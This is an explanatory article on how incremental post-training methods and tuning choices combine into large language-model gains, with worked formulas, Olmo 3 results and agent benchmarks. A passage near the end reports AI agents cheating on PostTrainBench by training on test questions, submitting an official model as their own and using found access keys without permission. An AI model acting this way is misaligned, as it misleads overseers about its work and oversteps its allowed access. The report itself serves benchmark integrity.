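# How incremental post-training improvements combine into large capability gains in language models

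## What post-training is and how its methods work

Post-training is everything developers do to a language model after pretraining, its main training on text. Pretraining runs over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a base model, which predicts how a given text continues. Post-training turns the base model into one that answers questions, follows instructions or repairs software. The term came out of OpenAI and first reached a wide public with the release of GPT-4 in 2023, according to *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), slides from a talk by a researcher who worked on the open Tülu models.

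Developers improve post-training in small steps. They change the examples, the scoring or the training code, check whether the score on a benchmark (a standard test) rises by a few points, and keep what works. Together, these changes can have a very large effect. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, so that for 18 months the gains in its models came from post-training alone. This is an outsider's claim, but if it is even roughly right, most of the change users noticed between GPT-4o and GPT-5 came from work done after pretraining. How small changes could add up to that much depends on what each method does to a model.

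### One question and four attempts

Suppose someone asks a base model, "Pens cost €2 for a pack of three. How much do 12 pens cost?" The model may continue with the answer, or it may just as well continue with two more questions about pencils and rulers, because text that contains one such question is often a worksheet. Pretraining rewards plausible continuations, whether or not they help the person who asked.

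Suppose that a developer has got the model as far as trying to answer, and samples four attempts:

| Attempt | Working | Answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs, 4 × 2 = 8 | 8 | yes |
| B | 12 × 2 = 24 | 24 | no |
| C | 12 − 3 = 9, 9 × 2 = 18 | 18 | no |
| D | One pen costs 2/3, 12 × 2/3 = 8 | 8 | yes |

The same model produced all four because it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the sampler draws each token from those probabilities. We write $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to token $y_t$ after the question $x$ and the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$. Post-training changes these probabilities.

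Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) show in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that the common methods share one form of update. For each token in a text, they multiply the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$ (the direction in which to move the weights to make that token more likely) by a coefficient. The update makes the token more likely in that position if the coefficient is positive and less likely if it is negative. The methods differ in where the text comes from and who or what sets the coefficient.

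### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the text comes from outside, from a person or a stronger model, and the coefficient is 1 for every token. The developer supplies the question with a good worked solution $y$ of length $|y|$, and training minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Suppose the supplied solution reads like attempt A. If the model gives the token "8" a probability of 0.5 after "4 × 2 =", that token adds 0.69 to the sum. Once training raises the probability to 0.9, the token adds only 0.11. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but the set of texts is much smaller and more carefully chosen. Training on these texts is usually enough to stop the worksheet behaviour.

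A variant uses the model's own attempts as the examples. The developer samples the four attempts, discards B and C, and fine-tunes on A and D. Wang and colleagues call this RFT; it is also called rejection sampling. The coefficient becomes 1 for correct attempts and 0 for wrong ones, so the wrong attempts have no influence. If the developer keeps drawing fresh attempts from the updated model during training, the method is close to reinforcement learning.

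### Reward models and direct preference optimisation

Much of what people want from an answer has no automatic check. Attempts A and D both reach 8, and most readers would find A easier to follow. Preference optimisation starts from such judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred response the higher score. The usual formula takes the probability that a person prefers A to D to be $\sigma(r(A) - r(D))$, where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model then trains to maximise

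$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the one that SFT produced, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this movement. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards odd text that the reward model scores too highly. PPO, the standard algorithm for this, needs a lot of memory. Wang and colleagues count four models in memory at once: the one in training, the reference model, the reward model and a network that estimates expected reward.

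Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. The objective above has a known best solution, in which a response's probability is its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a normalising factor. Turned round, this expresses the reward as $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that is the same for every response to one question. The constant cancels when two responses are compared, so the developer can train on the pairs directly:

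$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(D)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(D)}\right).$$

The loss falls as A becomes more likely relative to D than it was at the start of training. Because only this relative change matters, the loss can fall even while A becomes less likely, as long as D's likelihood drops further.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

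Checking the price of the pens doesn't require a judge, because a few lines of code can compare the final number with 8, just as a test suite can run a piece of generated software. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses that check as the reward. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) describes the training loop. The dataset supplies only questions. A generator runs the current model to produce rollouts, which are complete attempts at a task. An environment scores the rollouts, and a trainer updates the model's weights and sends the new weights back to the generator.

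Most open models use some variant of an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each rollout with others on the same question. In its standard form it computes a group-relative advantage, the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Attempts A to D earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, which have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. (Code that uses $n-1$ in the standard deviation gets ±0.87 instead.) Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage as its coefficient, except where clipping limits oversized updates. Training therefore makes A and D more likely and B and C less likely, whereas rejection sampling would have ignored B and C.

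If only A had succeeded, its advantage would have been +1.73 and each of the three failures would have had −0.58, so a rare success gets a larger advantage than a common one. If all four had succeeded, or all four had failed, each reward would have equaled the mean and the question would have contributed nothing. This happens often in practice. When Chen and colleagues trained GLM-5, an open model, on software tasks, every rollout in the group passed on an average of 55% of the problems, and the average reward stayed flat. Groups usually have 8 or 16 rollouts, but the same article mentions 64 for a hard task such as writing code for graphics chips, where a small group might contain no successes.

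The signal is also crude, because it doesn't separate correct steps from mistaken ones. Attempt B goes wrong when it multiplies the number of pens by the price of a pack. It correctly calculates 12 × 2 as 24, but the token "24" gets the same −1 as the mistaken step before it. An attempt that added 3 + 2 + 3 and reached the correct answer of 8 by luck would earn as much as A.

### On-policy distillation

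On-policy distillation gives a separate signal for each token. The student, the model in training, generates its own attempt. A teacher model then reads the attempt and computes, at each position, which next tokens it would itself have considered likely. Training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's at all of those positions:

$$L_{\text{OPD}} = \sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

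We can return to attempt B with invented numbers. After "12", the student gave the multiplication sign a probability of 0.6, while the teacher, for which a division into packs is more likely, gives it 0.1. The log ratio for that token is $\ln(0.1/0.6) \approx -1.8$, so training strongly lowers the student's probability for it. After "12 × 2 =", both models put nearly all their probability on 24, so training changes that token's probability very little and the correction falls mainly on the multiplication sign, where the error began.

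The method therefore takes little compute where it applies. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's handbook *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, cites the Qwen team as reaching a frontier mathematics score with roughly a tenth of the compute that reinforcement learning took. But a suitable teacher model has to exist first, and training it also takes compute.

In ordinary distillation, the student copies solutions that the teacher wrote, which amounts to SFT. The difference matters because a student trained only on good solutions gets no practice at continuing after a mistake such as "12 × 2", though it makes such mistakes at test time. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) organises the field around this point. Learning from supplied text (off-policy) can introduce behaviour that the model would hardly ever produce by itself, while learning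 from its own attempts (on-policy) improves it in the situations it gets into. If all four attempts at a question fail, RLVR provides no learning signal on that question until some attempt succeeds, so the question calls for supplied text or a teacher.

### Measuring the result: pass@1 and pass@k

Since the same model can get a question right and wrong on successive tries, developers report pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of $k$ attempts. Pass@1 is the share solved in a single attempt. To estimate these for one problem they usually sample $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

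$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

the probability that $k$ attempts drawn from the $n$ include a correct one. The pens question, with $n=4$ and $c=2$, has a pass@1 of 0.5, a pass@2 of 0.83 and a pass@4 of 1.

Pass@1 can rise while pass@4 stays the same. Suppose a test has two questions. The model solves the pens question in two attempts out of four and never solves the other, harder one. Pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 50%. If training makes the model answer the pens question correctly every time but doesn't help with the harder one, pass@1 doubles to 50%. Pass@4 stays at 50% because the model still solves only the question it could already solve on some attempts. For many uses this gain in reliability is what matters, since a customer wants the first answer to be right. But it is a different kind of progress from solving the harder question, and readers can't tell which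 kind occurred from pass@1 alone.

### How the pipeline grew

Developers run these methods in sequence. Each stage has its own data and objective and starts from the previous stage's checkpoint (its saved weights). Lambert's slides show how the sequence changed.

InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in March 2022, set the pattern with three steps: SFT on demonstrations that people wrote, training a reward model on human comparisons, and PPO against that reward model. In 2024, recipes such as those of Meta's Llama 3 and Tülu 3 kept this basic structure but added steps, and RLVR also came into use. DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025, made large-scale reinforcement learning the centre of the recipe. DeepSeek first produced R1-Zero by running reinforcement learning directly on a base model, without SFT, then used R1-Zero to seed reasoning behaviour in the full run. The full run had four stages: SFT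 on reasoning, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, SFT on selected attempts, and a final round of reinforcement learning.

By 2026, some recipes had split the single sequence of training stages into separate branches. For MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi trains a specialist for each domain from a shared SFT model, then combines the specialists into one student through on-policy distillation. Lambert lists DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra as later users of this method, along with the latest GPT models, though his slide cites no source for the GPT models. He thinks the structure of the recipe changed more in the past year than in the three years before it.

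R1's alternation between SFT and reinforcement learning fits the distinction that Zhao and colleagues draw. Training on supplied text makes a behaviour possible, reinforcement learning makes it reliable, and another round of SFT trains the model on its best attempts before the next round of reinforcement learning. A longer pipeline also gives developers more places to make small improvements, but more places where one change can undo another.

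### How much compute it takes

Until around September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The techniques behind reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs 200 million dollars to pretrain and 2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, a developer could get equal performance by spending only 20 million on pretraining and the same 2 million on post-training, which raises post-training's share of the total from 1% to 9%.

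This is Epoch AI's explanation of why GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 yet beat it at tasks such as coding and search. OpenAI could have given the larger model the same post-training. Epoch AI guesses that it lacked the time, because scaling up post-training requires building good training tasks and running many experiments, which are slower on a larger model. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, varies with the benchmark, and covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute was still rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

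In June 2025, Patel and Kourabi (2025) still described laboratories' spending on reinforcement learning as generally small next to pretraining in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, another SemiAnalysis article. The firm has since estimated how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their compute. In that estimate, pretraining falls from 67% in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the last quarter of 2026, while post-training with reinforcement learning rises from 5% to 55%. Lambert reproduces the chart in slides dated 20 November 2026 and credits it to SemiAnalysis by way of OfficeChai, a news site.

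These figures are an outside estimate, since neither company publishes this breakdown, and the later quarters, including the 55%, are projections. They also cover all of the two companies' compute, including what goes to serving customers and to experiments that never reach a product, so a 55% share does not mean that 55% of the compute behind any particular model went into its post-training. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* shows how much this distinction matters. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* allows a rough check for one of the companies, putting OpenAI's 2025 compute at about half research and training and half serving users. The SemiAnalysis projection leaves 38% for everything other than training at the end of 2026, so unless Anthropic's split is very different, the share for serving users would have to be noticeably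 smaller than OpenAI's was a year earlier. The direction of the shift therefore seems solid, but the exact percentages are much less certain. Scale AI, which sells training data and environments to laboratories, reports a similar shift in its own business. Its head of product for agents told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that more than half of its training work now involves reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months before. This measures a vendor's orders, though, and is only weak evidence about compute.

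This training has become more expensive as the tasks have grown longer. A model can answer the pens question in seconds. Lambert shows a Microsoft AI chart of a million rollouts from one day of a production run, in which the median attempt lasted 7 minutes for a maths or science problem and 93 minutes for a software engineering task, across 249 turns of reading output and acting on it. Each group needs many such attempts, and where no automatic check exists, another language model has to read and grade them.

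### What counts as an incremental improvement

An incremental improvement is a change to the data, the reward, the algorithm, the infrastructure or the order of stages that raises a score by a few points. With data like the pens question, a developer might replace the problems that every attempt already solves, which made up 55% in the GLM-5 run, with harder ones. A change to the reward can be as simple as making the checker accept "8.00" and "eight euros", so that correct attempts stop earning 0. Verma's example of a change to the algorithm is Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes a bias towards ever longer responses. Infrastructure changes affect scores less directly. In the GLM-5 run, the trainer spent 74% of its time waiting for rollouts, and a better match between generator and trainer would have allowed more training on the same machines. A developer could also change the order of stages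 by moving preference optimisation from before reinforcement learning to after it.

Post-training does not include training a new base model or giving a finished model more reasoning time or more attempts at test time, although both can raise the same scores.

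## Finding candidate improvements

Developers find changes like these by trial. They choose a set of development evaluations to run after every experiment, and hold out another set that they do not use for decisions. They read the current model's failures, change one thing that might fix them, and test the change by training a small model or running a short job. They keep the change if the scores rise, then repeat the process.

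### The loop in practice

The fullest public record of this loop is probably *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes what the team tried at each stage of building a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The team also released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints. They borrowed a good deal from Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, including many of its prompts and its procedure for removing test questions from the training data.

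For instruction following, they used IFEval to guide development and held back a second test, IFBench. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that code can check, such as a word limit. Their training prompts used some of the same types of instruction as IFEval, so a higher IFEval score could reflect only practice on those types. In the 7B "thinking" model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, the final reinforcement learning stage raised IFEval from 75.9 to 88.2 and IFBench from 28.3 to 41.6. The gain carried over to the unseen test, although the model still failed more than half of it.

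A development set that is too narrow can also hide losses in other skills. When Ettinger and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on instruction-following prompts alone, the model scored higher on IFEval but lower on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares chat answers. Training on a mix of domains reached a similar IFEval score without that loss. A team that looked only at IFEval would have had no reason to prefer the mix. Covering many skills takes a lot of compute, though. Evaluation accounted for 10 to 20% of the compute that Ettinger and colleagues used to develop the 7B recipe.

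Papers rarely describe the step of reading failures, but *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives rules for it, written for an AI agent that runs post-training experiments. After each evaluation, the agent must look at 15 randomly chosen examples, each with the input, the expected answer, the model's output and the score. It must then sort the main failures into problems with the data, the training, or the template that formats the model's input and output. Suppose a model answers the pens question correctly and then writes three new questions about rulers. More maths data won't help, because the fault lies in how the model learned to stop.

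The agent also keeps a log of what it changed, why, and what happened. With all the rules in place, it completed 111 rounds of training and evaluation and kept 7 improvements, discarding about 94% of its attempts. When Yu and colleagues removed the logging and planning rules, it completed 30 rounds and kept 2, partly because it lost track of which checkpoint it was supposed to evaluate.

Changing one thing at a time makes the result of a round easier to interpret. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper about another system of agents, describes an experiment in which an agent added worked reasoning to its training examples and also began packing several short examples into one training sequence. Nobody could tell which of the two had changed the score. When the system had to change one component per round, it scored 37.8 on a test of automated post-training, compared with 34.2 without that rule.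 The comparison covers only one base model, with 1.7 billion parameters, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### How the Olmo 3 team chose its data

For supervised fine-tuning, Ettinger and colleagues used a base mix of 100,000 examples, small enough to keep the compute for each test low and good enough on reasoning benchmarks to serve as a baseline. They then trained a separate model for each candidate dataset, on the base mix plus up to 100,000 examples from that dataset. In two further tests, they replaced the code examples in the base mix. All the runs started from a checkpoint of the previous generation, OLMo 2.

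| Training data | Average of nine tests | IFEval (instructions) | HumanEval+ (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base mix | 39.2 | 35.7 | 35.4 |
| + Synthetic 2 (verified solutions) | 47.3 | 53.4 | 39.6 |
| + Persona IF (precise instructions) | 45.9 | 70.4 | 25.0 |
| + WildChat and OpenAssistant (chat) | 44.2 | 48.8 | 28.7 |
| + Aya (multilingual) | 41.9 | 39.6 | 30.5 |
| + Safety | 40.9 | 40.9 | 31.7 |
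| Code replaced by Dolci Python Algorithms | 36.9 | 29.4 | 30.5 |
| Code replaced by Nemotron Code | 34.5 | 26.6 | 22.6 |

Some large trade-offs don't show in the average. Persona IF nearly doubled the IFEval score but lowered the code score by ten points. Dolci Python Algorithms lowered the average but raised the score on another coding test, MBPP, from 34.7 to 37.8. The team found that nearly every dataset helped on some evaluation, so it put at least part of each one into the final mix. Dolci Python Algorithms supplied about a fifth of the 2.27 million examples. Deciding whether to keep a candidate therefore meant judging which skills the mix still lacked. The additions also enlarged the training set, by as much as 100%, so some of the gain in those rows may come simply from having more examples.

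Preference data needed a different approach because imitation had stopped helping. A development version of the 7B model averaged 70.3 after supervised fine-tuning. Further fine-tuning on answers from Qwen3 32B, a stronger open model that averages 83.2 on the same tests, lowered its average to 64.5. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that these answers were weaker than the examples the model had already learned from. They then paired each answer with one from Qwen3 0.6B, a much weaker model that averages 35.1, and trained with DPO to prefer the better of the two. The average rose to 72.9. Since DPO trains only on the difference between two answers, a clear contrast can be useful even when copying the better answer does harm. Scores on the American competition maths test AIME 2025 rose from 58.8 to 66.3, but IFEval scores fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

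Tülu 3 built its preference pairs by collecting answers from a varied pool of models and having a judge model rate them. This was harder for Olmo 3's thinking models because few open models had visible reasoning. Long reasoning answers also take a lot of compute to generate, so the team compared prompt mixes using short answers and generated long ones only for the three that did best.

Reinforcement learning experiments were too slow to test every combination, so the team trained on one dataset at a time for 500 to 1,000 steps from an intermediate checkpoint and tracked the evaluation results. It tested changes to the algorithm on maths alone, and occasionally trained on the whole mixture to check that training stayed stable. The final run used about 105,000 prompts from the most promising datasets, with slightly more weight on maths and instruction following. The team developed this mixture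 on the 7B model and reused it for the 32B model because it had no compute or time to repeat the search. Choices made on small models may not hold for larger ones.

### Difficulty filtering

Even in a good dataset, many prompts contribute nothing to reinforcement learning, such as the 55% of problems in the GLM-5 run that the model solved on every attempt. Developers can identify these prompts mathematically and remove them.

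Suppose the current model solves a question with probability $p$. With a reward $r$ of 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is $p$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. Reinforcement learning follows the gradient of $p$, which is

$$\nabla p = \mathbb{E}\big[(r-p)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

This is a covariance between the reward and the direction that makes each attempt more likely. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

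$$\|\nabla p\| \le \sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\|^2}.$$

If the model always or never solves the question, the variance $p(1-p)$ and the gradient are both zero, however many attempts the developer samples. The variance is largest at $p = 0.5$.

In between, a question can still be useless in a particular round, because all the attempts in its group happen to get the same reward. For a group of $G$ attempts the chance of this is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight attempts it comes to:

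| Chance of solving the question | Variance | Groups of eight with no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 0.01 | 92% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 43% |
| 25% or 75% | 0.19 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1% |

Standard GRPO partly hides this pattern because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges the updates from very easy and very hard questions. Ettinger and colleagues left the division out for this reason. Without it, if only attempt A at the pens question succeeds, its advantage is 0.75 rather than 1.73.

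The Olmo 3 team filtered prompts at two points. Before training the 7B model, they generated eight attempts at each prompt from the checkpoint where reinforcement learning would start, and removed every prompt the model solved six or more times (a pass rate above 62.5%). During training, they discarded any group of attempts at the same prompt whose rewards were all the same. Discarding groups shrinks the batch, so an earlier method generated attempts for three times as many prompts as each batch needed. The Olmo 3 system instead kept requesting attempts until the batch was full of usable groups, which wasted less and made training more stable.

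The most obvious drawback of filtering is the compute needed to generate the attempts. Attempts in the Olmo 3 training runs averaged more than 10,000 tokens. If the filtering attempts were about as long, eight attempts at each of the 105,000 surviving prompts would total over 8 billion tokens before training began, and the rejected prompts would add more. The team skipped this pass for the 32B model and started from the prompts it had filtered for the 7B model, although different questions will be easy for a larger model.

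Eight attempts also give only a rough estimate of a question's solve rate. A question that the model solves exactly half the time, the most informative kind, still has about a 14% chance of being solved six or more times and filtered out. The filter also removes most questions with a true solve rate of 75%, though their variance is three quarters of the maximum and the model could still learn to answer them more reliably. A filter that runs only once becomes outdated, since a question that was hard at the start of the run may be trivial halfway through. Filtering out easy prompts also leaves in the questions that the model never solves, and each of these takes a full group of attempts whenever the sampler draws it.

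The choice of model for filtering prompts may not matter much. Ettinger and colleagues trained their SFT model once on prompts filtered with that model and once on prompts filtered with the stronger DPO model, and the results were similar. The first set included additional prompts that were already easy for the DPO model, but training on them apparently helped little.

### Rewards, length limits and hidden faults

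When nearly all attempts fail, a developer can change the reward instead of the prompts. *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO* (Dumitru, Rane and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scale AI did this with 3,000 tasks that require a model to use databases, calendars and other software over many steps. A judge model checked each attempt against a list of criteria, and the reward was the share of essential criteria that the attempt met.

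One published attempt at reviewing billing complaints shows why partial credit can help. The model retrieved the billing tickets but picked the wrong one, then looked up who wrote its first comment and when that person last logged in. It then looked for customer feedback in a financial data tool and retrieved a company's share prices. An all-or-nothing reward would give this attempt the same score as one that achieved nothing, but a checklist can give credit for a correct step such as retrieving the billing tickets.

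After training, Qwen2.5-14B reached the 75% pass mark on 17.3% of tasks in the MCP Atlas benchmark, up from 7.7%. If every training task had started with a 7.7% chance of success, an all-or-nothing reward would have left about 53% of groups of eight attempts without a signal, so the explanation is plausible. But Dumitru and colleagues report no run with an all-or-nothing reward, and they changed other things in the same setup. Scale AI sells this kind of training data.

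The researchers also set length limits. A single long database reply could fill half of the model's context window, so they truncated tool outputs and capped the number of steps. Before training, the model often reached the cap without declaring itself finished, but afterwards it usually stopped on its own. Some of the existing reasoning examples that the Olmo 3 team collected broke off at 16,000 tokens, so the team regenerated them with a 32,000-token limit and discarded any that were still incomplete. It also tried overlong filtering, which leaves attempts that hit the limit out of the training update, but dropped it after seeing no consistent improvement.

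Other gains come from fixing faults that produce no error message. A base model needs to learn to emit an end-of-sequence token when its answer is complete, and a wrong setting for this token makes it keep generating text after a correct answer. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 23 of 100 post-training sessions run by AI agents, the trained model failed to stop properly. In the sessions that raised scores, the early gains typically came from correcting the training and output format.

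Numerical mismatches are harder to notice. In reinforcement learning, the generator and the trainer can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token from the same weights. Suppose the generator gives a token a probability of 0.25 and the trainer computes 0.30. The trainer would then learn from the token as if it had been sampled with the trainer's own probabilities. Olmo 3's training code multiplies each token's update by the ratio of the two probabilities, 1.2 in this example, and caps the ratio so that no token dominates. Ettinger and colleagues report no separate score for this correction, so its contribution is unknown.

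They did measure the effect of faster infrastructure. In a fixed test, the old system generated 881 tokens a second. Starting a new attempt as soon as any other finished raised this to 975, better use of the processors raised it to 1,358, and updating the generator's weights without waiting for its current attempts to end raised it to 2,949. A 7B run that had taken about 15 days then took 6, with a similar final score. Faster infrastructure doesn't change the result of a given run, but it lets the team try more candidates in the same time.

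Many such changes together can improve a model a lot without a new round of pretraining. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert describes two versions of OLMoE Instruct, another open model. His team raised the average on its post-training evaluations from 35 in the first version to 48 in the second while leaving most of pretraining untouched. Lambert doesn't list the changes, so readers can't tell how much each one contributed. He also counts "mid-training", the use of high-quality text at the end of pretraining, as part of post-training, so some of the gain may come from work that a narrower definition would exclude.

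### Letting AI agents run the loop

The loop consists of reading outputs, editing code and starting jobs, all of which AI agents can now do. *PostTrainBench* (2026), by Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, measures how well they do it. An agent gets a base model, a target benchmark, one H100 graphics processor and ten hours. According to Epoch AI, the base models have between 1 and 4 billion parameters, and the agent gets no starter code or human help. Four base models and seven benchmarks make 28 tasks. The benchmarks cover mathematics (AIME 2025 and GSM8K), code (HumanEval), calling software functions (BFCL), science questions (GPQA), open-ended chat (Arena-Hard) and health advice (HealthBench).

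The final score is a weighted average of the benchmark scores. Each benchmark's weight is proportional to $1/(s_{\text{instruct}} - s_{\text{base}})$, where $s_{\text{instruct}}$ is the score of the developers' official instruction-tuned models and $s_{\text{base}}$ is the score of the base models. Benchmarks that official post-training improved less therefore count more, and one point on GPQA counts as much as about three on BFCL.

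| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Base models, untouched | 7.5 |
| Best agent in the March 2026 paper | 23.2 |
| AutoTrainess with GPT-5.4 | 26.9 |
| RSI-Dojo, 35B agent | 30.0 |
| Claude Code with GLM-5.2 | 31.7 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 |
| TrainExplorer with GLM-5.2 | 39.0 |
| Official instruction-tuned models | 51.1 |

Agents have improved quickly, but these numbers come from different papers, so small gaps between them mean little. GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, scored 23.2 when Yu and colleagues ran it and 19.0 in *TrainExplorer*'s table. That difference is larger than the gain from AutoTrainess, which raised the same model's score from 23.2 to 26.9. The evidence for AutoTrainess is stronger with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a weaker model, whose score rose from 12.1 to 19.6. The parts of AutoTrainess also depend on one another. On one base model, the agent scored 26.7 with no special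 rules and 32.6 with all of them, but 20.2 when only the training rules were missing.

Agents also tend to pick a familiar method at the start and then only adjust it. To counter this, *TrainExplorer* first lists possible strategies from a library of more than 300 papers. It switched strategy in 37.5% of cases, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code, and with the same underlying model it scored 39.0 against 31.7.

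Gao and colleagues trained the agent itself. They turned datasets from research papers and an evaluation platform into 281 post-training tasks, had frontier models attempt them, and kept 324 sessions that followed sound practice and produced a measurably better model. Fine-tuning on these sessions raised a 9B agent's score from 7.72 to 16.46 and a 35B agent's from 13.08 to 29.95. The 9B agent had started close to the score of the untouched base models because it had improved on them in only one of the 28 cases. After fine-tuning, it did so in 15 cases and the 35B agent in 26.

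How the team selected sessions mattered greatly. On a shorter version of the benchmark, the 35B agent scored 53.3 when the team filtered for both good practice and good results, 30.7 with the practice filter alone and 26.1 with the results filter alone. But filtering by results has the same drawback as filtering prompts by difficulty. Sessions on hard mathematics rarely ended in a measurable improvement, so few of them passed the filter, and the agent scored zero on AIME in that version.

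Gao and colleagues also helped the agents by downloading datasets in advance, including ones that other agents had used in sessions published on the benchmark's website. This makes it easier to find suitable data, which is a large part of the task. They gave the same help to the rival models they tested themselves, and used a less powerful processor than the official one, so their own comparisons are fairer than comparisons with the official leaderboard.

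Some agents raised their scores by cheating. Rank and colleagues caught them training on the test questions, downloading an official instruction-tuned model and submitting it as their own, and using access keys they found, without permission, to generate training data. The benchmark's team published a hardened version in July 2026. Other cases are less clearly cheating. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used a larger local model as a teacher in 10 of its 28 tasks, which the rules allow, but Gao and colleagues point out that this can be a rather simple way to raise a score.

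Agents can overfit to a benchmark without cheating. They often evaluate on a small sample of it to save time. Gao and colleagues observed that once scores on the sample stop rising, further tuning may improve only the sample score, and that the better sessions return to the full benchmark. Even the full benchmark gives limited protection against overfitting. In *TrainExplorer*, the system submits whichever of its models scored highest on the same evaluator that produces the final result. The system has no separate test like IFBench in the Olmo 3 project, and picking the best of many attempts on one test favours models that scored well by chance.

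The comparison with official models also needs care because an agent trains a separate model for each benchmark, while an official model has to handle every task. The system in *TrainExplorer* beat the official models on function calling, 92 to 85, but trailed them 11 to 29 on AIME and 35 to 70 on open-ended chat. Agents do best on tasks where a model mainly has to learn a format. Gains on these tasks are large because a base model with no post-training starts near zero.

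These experiments don't show whether an agent could find another three points of improvement in a model that specialists have already tuned for months. Such a model already has many of the known fixes, single experiments on it take days, and a change that raises its score on one benchmark may lower it on another. Gao and colleagues also note that their trained agents improve smaller models but have not yet produced a better successor to themselves.

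## Telling a real gain from noise, leakage and a weak baseline

A gain of one to three points is often smaller than the random error of the test that measures it. A developer who keeps every change that raises the score will keep some that do nothing, and these may make up much of the recipe. Scores can also rise without any gain in skill because the model saw the test questions in training or the developer measured the starting model badly.

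### How many questions it takes to see one point

AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a model that solves 27 of them scores 90%. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score $\bar{s}$ on $n$ questions and the true one, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{30}} \approx 0.055,$$

or 5.5 points. One more correct answer adds 3.3 points, so a single pass over the test can't even register a one-point gain.

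Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions a comparison needs. With one attempt per question it comes to

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{v}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the gain to detect and $v$ is the variance, per question, of the difference between the two models. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real gain of that size four times out of five.

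Suppose a change raises a model's true accuracy from 90% to 91%. If the old and new versions answer different questions, $v$ is the sum of their separate variances, $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.91 \times 0.09 \approx 0.172$, and each version needs about 13,500 questions. If both answer the same questions, most of the differences are zero, because both versions succeed or both fail. Say they disagree on 4% of the questions, with the new version solving 2.5% that the old one missed and missing 1.5% that the old one solved. Then $v$ is about 0.04, and about 3,100 questions are enough. Miller calls this pairing a free reduction in error, since it only requires keeping the per-question results.

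| True gain from 90% | Different questions (per model) | Same questions, 10% disagreement | Same questions, 4% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 13,500 | 7,800 | 3,100 |
| 2 points | 3,200 | 2,000 | 780 |
| 3 points | 1,350 | 860 | 340 |

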